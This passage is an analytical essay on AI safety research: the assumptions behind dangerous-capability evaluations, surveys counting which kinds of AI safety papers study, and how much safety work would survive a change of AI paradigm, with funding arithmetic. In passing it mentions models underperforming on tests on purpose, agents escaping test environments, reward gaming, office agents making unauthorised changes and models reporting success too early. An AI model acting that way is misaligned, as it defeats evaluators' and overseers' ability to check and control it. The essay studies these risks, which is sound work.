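Google DeepMind published its assumptions voluntarily and chose which ones to include. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that regulators require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations, the tests they use to argue that a model is safe. In a typical evaluation, testers identify ways a model could cause harm, design simpler "proxy" tasks that measure the abilities it would need, and try to get the model to do them. If the model fails, they infer that it is not dangerous.

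That inference needs at least three assumptions:

- The testers have thought of every important route to harm.
- A model that fails the proxy task would also fail the dangerous one.
- The testers have brought out the model's full ability.

ARC-AGI-3 shows how easily a test can understate a model's ability. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on the official test, about a fifth of what it scored when it could keep its reasoning. A model may also underperform on purpose.

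Barnett and Thiergart, who work at MIRI, think testers might be able to justify these assumptions for misuse if they understand the threats as well as malicious users do. They see no current way to justify the assumptions for AI that acts on its own, because it might find ways to cause harm that no person has considered.

Predictions about future models also depend on assuming that a weaker warning ability always appears before the dangerous one, and that the gap between them is large enough for testers to notice. The best models scored below 1 per cent on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3 in the spring of 2026, and 62.7 per cent by early September. A developer who tested every six months could have found almost no ability in one test and close to human performance in the next.

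Under the proposal, developers would publish their assumptions and reasons wherever this was safe, and independent experts would review them. Development would stop if tests revealed unacceptable danger or if the justifications were inadequate. For high-risk systems, each assumption would have to hold with very high probability. Barnett and Thiergart believe developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions, so a strict version of the rule would halt work on such systems immediately. Regulators unwilling to halt work could still require developers to list their assumptions and submit them to outside review.

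They could also require developers to say in advance what evidence would make them abandon an assumption. If Shah and colleagues had named an ARC-AGI score at which they would stop putting off work on goal drift, GPT-6 Astra would have passed almost any score they might have chosen.

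## What the field covers and what would survive a change of paradigm

A published list of assumptions covers only one developer's plan or tests. Several groups of researchers have counted the field's papers to find out which kinds of AI it studies and which it neglects.

### Techniques and artefacts

*AI Paradigms and AI Safety* (Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2020) divides AI paradigms into techniques and artefacts. A technique is a method for building AI, such as neural networks or planning. An artefact is a kind of system, such as an agent, which perceives and acts, or an "extender", which adds to a person's abilities. Some dangers come from combining a particular technique with a particular artefact. For example, a classifier is hard to interpret if it is a deep neural network, but not if it is a simple decision tree. Other dangers come from mistaking one artefact for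 another, as when drivers treat a driver-assistance system as a self-driving car.

Gauthier's list is mostly about techniques, so it is a poor guide to changes in what people build. In the years after ChatGPT appeared, developers turned chatbots into agents by giving them tools and memory. The technique, training a transformer on text and then with RL, changed much less than the systems built with it. But several assumptions that hold for a plain chatbot fail for these agents, such as the assumption that there is a clear boundary between the system and its environment.

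Hernández-Orallo and colleagues took 14 categories of technique from earlier studies of keywords in AI papers. Researchers from several disciplines independently listed kinds of AI artefact, then revised their lists until they agreed on ten. The team also grouped safety problems into 22 issues. They then searched about 111,000 documents from 1970 to 2017 in AI Topics, an archive kept by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. About 11,000 were research papers, and roughly 1,500 of those contained at least one of more than 100 safety terms.

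The safety papers discussed reliability and robustness far more than any other issue. They linked agents to the widest range of problems and contained little about evolutionary or probabilistic methods. The team also suggested asking whether systems such as chatbots might break out of their constraints, a danger the literature mostly discussed for other artefacts. That was a good suggestion, since the agents that escaped from test environments in 2026 were language models.

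### A lag of about five years

Safety research took up new paradigms later than the rest of AI research. Knowledge representation, which stores facts and rules in explicit form, peaked in AI research in the mid-1980s but in safety papers only in the early 1990s. Agents became prominent in AI research in the late 1990s and peaked in safety papers in the early 2000s. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues estimated the delay at about five years and concluded that safety researchers react to dominant paradigms instead of anticipating new ones.

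The evidence for the exact figure is weak. The 1,500 papers span 48 years, which is about 31 a year and presumably far fewer in the early decades, so a handful of papers could move a peak. The team compared four pairs of peaks, but two of those pairs probably reflect the same event, because the "extractor" artefact includes expert systems, which relied on knowledge representation.

The response to language models was faster, at least by one measure. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) classified 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024, or from 1.5 to 4.0 per cent of the total. This rise came one to two years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, though about four years after GPT-3. A lag of a year or two would still matter if a new kind of system became dangerous within months.

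### What counting words can miss

The search of AI Topics found no real link between RL and "safe exploration and side effects", which looks wrong because these are mainly problems for agents that learn by acting. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues acknowledged that the archive might not include the venues that published such work, but still called the safety of RL an important gap.

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reached a very different result using two large indexes of mainly peer-reviewed research. It narrowed nearly 2,800 search results to 383 papers and found that safe RL was one of four main clusters. The search ran until November 2023, so research on the topic may have grown since, but the archive's limited coverage probably explains more of the difference.

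Keywords cause other errors. "Alignment" can mean lining up two images, and "bias" can be a purely statistical term. A paper may also mention a technique and a danger without connecting them. The choice of categories also affects the results. For example, distribution shift appeared to belong mostly to knowledge representation, perhaps because the team had grouped it with "belief revision", a term from that area.

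Hidden assumptions are even harder to find, because authors rarely name what they take for granted. A paper may depend on stationary data without using the word "stationary", so a search for that word would miss it. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh got somewhat closer to finding these assumptions by reading the papers and sorting them by the risk they addressed. Of eight types of risk, noise and outliers was the most common, and changing distributions was the second least common. This suggests that few researchers were studying what happens when stationarity fails, although some work on outliers overlaps with that problem. The review left out online forums and most preprints, where much safety research first appears.

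### Where the work is concentrated

AI companies' safety research is concentrated in a few areas. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 relevant papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about making better use of human feedback and 19 were about interpretability. Only two were about "safety by design", which looks for alternatives to deep learning that might be safer from the start. None was mainly about controlling AI systems that may be misaligned.

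Companies don't publish everything, so Delaney and colleagues also examined their incentives. They expected little change for safety by design, because it is speculative, regulators can't easily demand it, and it doesn't improve current products.

Silva and Oduro's more recent and much larger count includes 2,182 safety papers. The annual total rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of all papers. Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) and alignment training made up 72 per cent of the safety papers. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and how they reason, had 37 papers, and control had two.

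These totals depend heavily on how safety is defined. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched a similar set of conferences by keyword and found over 2,000 safety papers in 2025, about 12 per cent of all papers. They included work on discrimination and factual accuracy, whereas Silva and Oduro used a language model to select papers about highly capable systems and put most work on social bias under ethics.

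Both studies looked for gaps that have nothing to do with paradigms and could remain even if the field prepared for every possible architecture. Silva and Oduro found that only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. Chalkidis and Søgaard found that ten of about 18,000 papers covered threats to users' thinking and mental health, such as losing skills through over-reliance on AI.

If most AI is of one kind, most safety work should probably be about that kind. Whether this concentration is dangerous depends on how much of the work would carry over to another kind of AI.

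### If the next dangerous AI is not a language model

In 2026 safety researchers debated whether work on language models would still help if the first AI able to seize control were something else. It might gain most of its ability by adding to a memory bank, depend on a symbolic reasoning system, or learn to pursue goals before it learned much about the world. It might also be a group of AIs far more capable than any single member. The optimistic answer depends on assuming that the new system would not be vastly superhuman and that developers could train it to do specific things.

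Tests for dangerous abilities and auditing agents would carry over most easily to a new paradigm, because they need only a system's behaviour. Control methods, which limit and watch what an AI can do, often require only that the AI is a program running on a computer. Google DeepMind's plan defines the current paradigm as learning and search, and many current methods require only learning. Monitoring written reasoning is an exception, because it needs a system that reasons in readable text.

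Some interpretability research might carry over to a new paradigm. One common method breaks a network's activity into many components, only a few of which are active at once. This could work on other systems, since any general AI needs only a small part of its knowledge for a given task. If different AIs learn similar internal representations of the world, researchers could translate an unfamiliar system's representations into those of a language model and read them with existing tools. But different teams have mapped the concepts inside a single model differently, so relying on this similarity would be risky.

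Researchers could repeat many other experiments even if the old results no longer applied. They could train the new system to hide an objective and ask independent teams to find it, or give it tasks with exploitable rewards and see what else it learned. The answers might well differ. When Qiu and colleagues changed only the training method, it affected whether a language model gamed its reward. A test can also stop measuring what it was designed to measure. For example, one that reliably identifies flattering chatbots may not predict how another kind of AI treats its users.

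The field has already been through one such change, from game-playing agents to language models, and three cases from it are instructive:

- Learned reward models, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018 as a way to align RL agents, became a standard part of training chatbots.
- Goal misgeneralization carried over as an idea, from an agent that ran past a coin to a language model that asked needless questions. The remedy of moving the coin has no simple equivalent for a general assistant.
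- Penalties for side effects mostly did not carry over, because they needed a list of actions and a way of doing nothing. The problem remained, and office agents still make changes that nobody authorised.

The problem survived in all three cases, but the method in only one. Three hand-picked cases cannot establish a rate, but they suggest that knowing what to look for stays useful longer than knowing how to fix it.

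Repeating experiments also takes time and access. Language models now do much of the programming, which should make reruns faster. But if outside researchers can't access a new kind of system until its release, they will have to repeat their experiments while people are already using it.

### Language models as builders of their successors

Today's models could also matter indirectly, by helping to build whatever replaces them. Google DeepMind similarly hopes that each generation of AI will help to align the next. Both depend on the earlier models being aligned. Even a model without bad intentions could do harm by reporting success too early on work that people cannot easily check. Making language models honest and careful would therefore be useful even if they later became obsolete. Trusted models could also monitor the new system. But more reliable models would speed up the building of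 dangerous successors as well as safe ones.

The change may also be gradual. Developers could add new kinds of layer to a transformer and later remove the old ones, with no clear point at which it stopped being a transformer. A gradual change would help safety researchers, because they could check whether their methods still work after each step.

Steven Byrnes, who traces chatbots' good behaviour to their imitation of people, is less hopeful. In *Foom & Doom 2* he expects future AI to be based on RL and to treat people as a resource to manipulate. He also expects an older fear to return, that an AI will follow an instruction literally and ignore common sense. If he is right, tests for language models would still run on the new systems, but the training that makes chatbots honest would have much less to build on. Some research from the 2010s would also become more relevant again.

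Combining Silva and Oduro's shares with rough guesses about each kind of work gives an idea of how much is at stake.

| Kind of research | Share of safety papers | Guess at value kept | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and monitoring | 35.7% | 40% | General methods may work, but particular findings would not |
| Red-teaming and adversarial robustness | 25.2% | 60% | Testers could reuse their tools but would need new attacks |
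| Alignment training | 18.2% | 40% | Much of it depends on a model that already imitates people |
| Evaluations, safeguards and related work | 11.9% | 70% | Most of it needs only behaviour |
| Scalable oversight and multi-agent safety | 6.0% | 70% | People would still need help to judge difficult work |
| Agent foundations | 1.7% | 90% | It assumes little about how developers build AI |
| Governance and strategy | 1.3% | 90% | The same institutions would still be in charge |

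If each research area is weighted by its number of papers, about 52 per cent of the field's value would survive a change of paradigm. This total is most sensitive to the estimate for interpretability, and would fall to about 41 per cent if interpretability kept only 10 per cent of its value. The number of papers is a crude measure of value, particularly for control, which would carry over very well but accounts for only two of the papers counted. Much of the work on control appears outside the main conferences.

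### Principles that outlast their proofs

John Wentworth, who studies the mathematics of abstraction, argued in *Look For Principles Which Will Carry Over To The Next Paradigm* (2022) that researchers should aim for this kind of durability from the start. His example is Emmy Noether's 1918 theorem, which links each symmetry in the laws of physics to a quantity that never changes. If the laws are the same today as yesterday, for instance, energy is conserved. Noether's proof covered only classical physics, but the principle carried over to quantum mechanics and helped physicists find the new theory.

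Wentworth does not recommend trying to jump straight to the next paradigm, because knowing where the current one fails still leaves too many possible replacements. Durable principles narrow the search. He compares this to working at start-ups, where most of the code was obsolete within a year but what the company had learned about its users remained useful.

Wentworth's warning example is Chris Olah's interpretability team, which did impressive work on image networks and then, Wentworth thinks, restarted from roughly zero on transformers. He was judging from outside the team, which did carry over some general ideas, such as looking for circuits of connected neurons. But that fits his argument quite well, since the general ideas outlasted the detailed findings.

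Such principles are hard to recognise in advance. Wentworth suggests trusting one's instincts and looking for simplicity and generality. But Galilean relativity, the older rule for how motion looks to different observers, was also simple and general, and his essay mentions it as a false assumption that physicists had to abandon before they could accept Einstein's theory. Noether's theorem is easy to choose a century later because physicists now know that it survived.

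Wentworth also predicted that the next paradigm was less than five years away. Nearly five years later, transformers still dominate, but he counted even the move from image classifiers to image generators as a paradigm shift. By that standard, the rise of reasoning models trained with RL might qualify, and much of the research on earlier chatbots is still in use.

Defenders of current methods reply that most progress in a mature field comes from solving small problems within its paradigm. They also doubt that AI needs a new paradigm before it can do all safety research itself. If it doesn't, people could hand the work to AI systems with good judgement, and those systems would deal with later paradigms. Developers could also stay with deep learning so that existing safety tools kept working, although their competitors might switch.

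The other side answers that a handover requires people to recognise good research. An AI might produce work that looks convincing but fails on the next kind of system, and people who had never studied what generalises would not be able to tell. People would also have to ensure that the AI's successors stayed aligned, which is most of the problem they hoped to hand over.

This last point is the more persuasive one for work that nobody can test. Much safety research can be tested, though, for instance by trying a monitor or an evaluation on systems with known faults. A gradual handover that began with testable work would be less risky than either side's description implies, but people would have to keep working on the hardest questions the longest.

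### Research that assumes less about how AI is built

Delaney and colleagues describe three approaches to safety by design. In agent foundations, researchers try to define ideas such as agency and optimisation precisely, so that engineers could design AI from principles instead of testing it afterwards. This includes work on agents that are part of their own environment. Researchers working on guaranteed safe AI aim for a mathematical proof that a system's risk is below a set threshold. Whole brain emulation would copy the workings of a human brain, in the hope that a system that thinks like a person would have more acceptable values.

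None of these needs transformers or chatbots, but each makes other assumptions:

| Approach | What it assumes instead |
|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Real systems resemble the idealised agents in the theory closely enough, and the theory will be ready in time |
| Guaranteed safe AI | People can write down what counts as harm, describe the relevant part of the world accurately, and still build a useful system |
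| Whole brain emulation | A copied brain would keep a person's good dispositions, and making one would be ethically acceptable |

The assumptions behind guaranteed safe AI are especially demanding. A proof about accidents in an office requires a mathematical model of the office and its staff, and it does not cover anything the model omits, such as a fish tank. The proof also requires a specification that matches what people want and a system that affects the world only in ways the model includes. The approach avoids depending on gradients or architecture, but it depends more on specified objectives, accurate hypotheses and a clear boundary, which are among the field's least reliable assumptions. Language models have become very good at mathematics, so finding the proofs may no longer be the main obstacle, but writing the right statement to prove is still difficult.

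Proofs could still be worthwhile for narrow systems, such as a controller for a power grid, where engineers can list most of what matters. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has put £59 million into such a programme. Delaney and colleagues note that demonstrably safe systems might be less capable than others at first, which would make it harder to persuade companies to use them.

Time is the larger problem for agent foundations. MIRI, once one of its main supporters, has moved away from it because it no longer expected significant results soon enough. That decision is not evidence against the mathematics, but it shows that research that doesn't depend on the current paradigm can still depend on a forecast of how much time is left.

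### When diversifying pays

Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of a paradigm shift, and half the value of paradigm-bound research would survive one. Both numbers are invented, although the second is close to the estimate from the table of papers. The expected value kept is

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85

or 85 per cent. In general it is 1 − q(1 − s), where q is the chance of a shift and s is the share that survives.

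| Chance of a shift | 20% survives | 50% survives | 80% survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 88% | 92.5% | 97% |
| 30% | 76% | 85% | 94% |
| 60% | 52% | 70% | 88% |

A chance of about 15 per cent that the paradigm shifts by 2030 seems more realistic. For most plausible numbers, the possibility of a shift is a weak reason to abandon research on current systems. If each extra pound achieved as much as the last, a funder should prefer paradigm-independent work only if it achieved more than 85 per cent as much per pound as research on current systems.

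That average treats both outcomes as equally important. If good safety research matters three times as much after a shift, perhaps because the new systems are more dangerous, the figure falls to (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 × 0.5) / (0.7 + 0.3 × 3), or about 72 per cent.

Extra pounds are not equally useful either, because the best projects in a neglected area are usually still unfunded. Suppose the value of each kind of research grows with the square root of its budget, so that four times the money gives twice the value. Suppose also that paradigm-independent work achieves 40 per cent as much as paradigm-bound work on the same budget, and that no shift can harm it. With a fraction x of the money going to paradigm-bound work, the total is

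0.85√x + 0.4√(1 − x)

The total is highest, at 0.94, when the independent work gets 0.4² / (0.85² + 0.4²), or about 18 per cent of the money. It is 0.85 if everything goes to paradigm-bound work. With no chance of a shift, the best share would still be about 14 per cent. In this example, diminishing returns are the main reason to diversify, and the risk of a shift adds only a little.

The actual shares are well below that. Safety by design made up 3 per cent of the companies' papers, and agent foundations made up 1.7 per cent of Silva and Oduro's. Paper counts don't measure spending, however, and 40 per cent may be generous for approaches with few practical results so far. At 10 per cent, the best share would be 1.4 per cent, and the field would already be diversified enough. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how productive such research is. Delaney and colleagues suggest that governments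 and philanthropists should consider backing different approaches from those the companies choose. That makes sense here, because companies already have commercial reasons to study their own products.

Control and behavioural testing are a cheaper way to diversify, because they help with current systems and should also work on many later ones. A funder can support them without expecting a paradigm shift.

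Timing matters more for theory than for behavioural tests. Engineers could adapt a set of tests within months of seeing a new kind of AI, but work on a theory that takes ten years has to begin long before anyone knows whether the theory will be needed. If powerful AI arrives by 2030, such a theory will probably be too late whether or not the paradigm changes. It is most likely to be useful if powerful AI arrives later, which would also leave more time for a paradigm shift.
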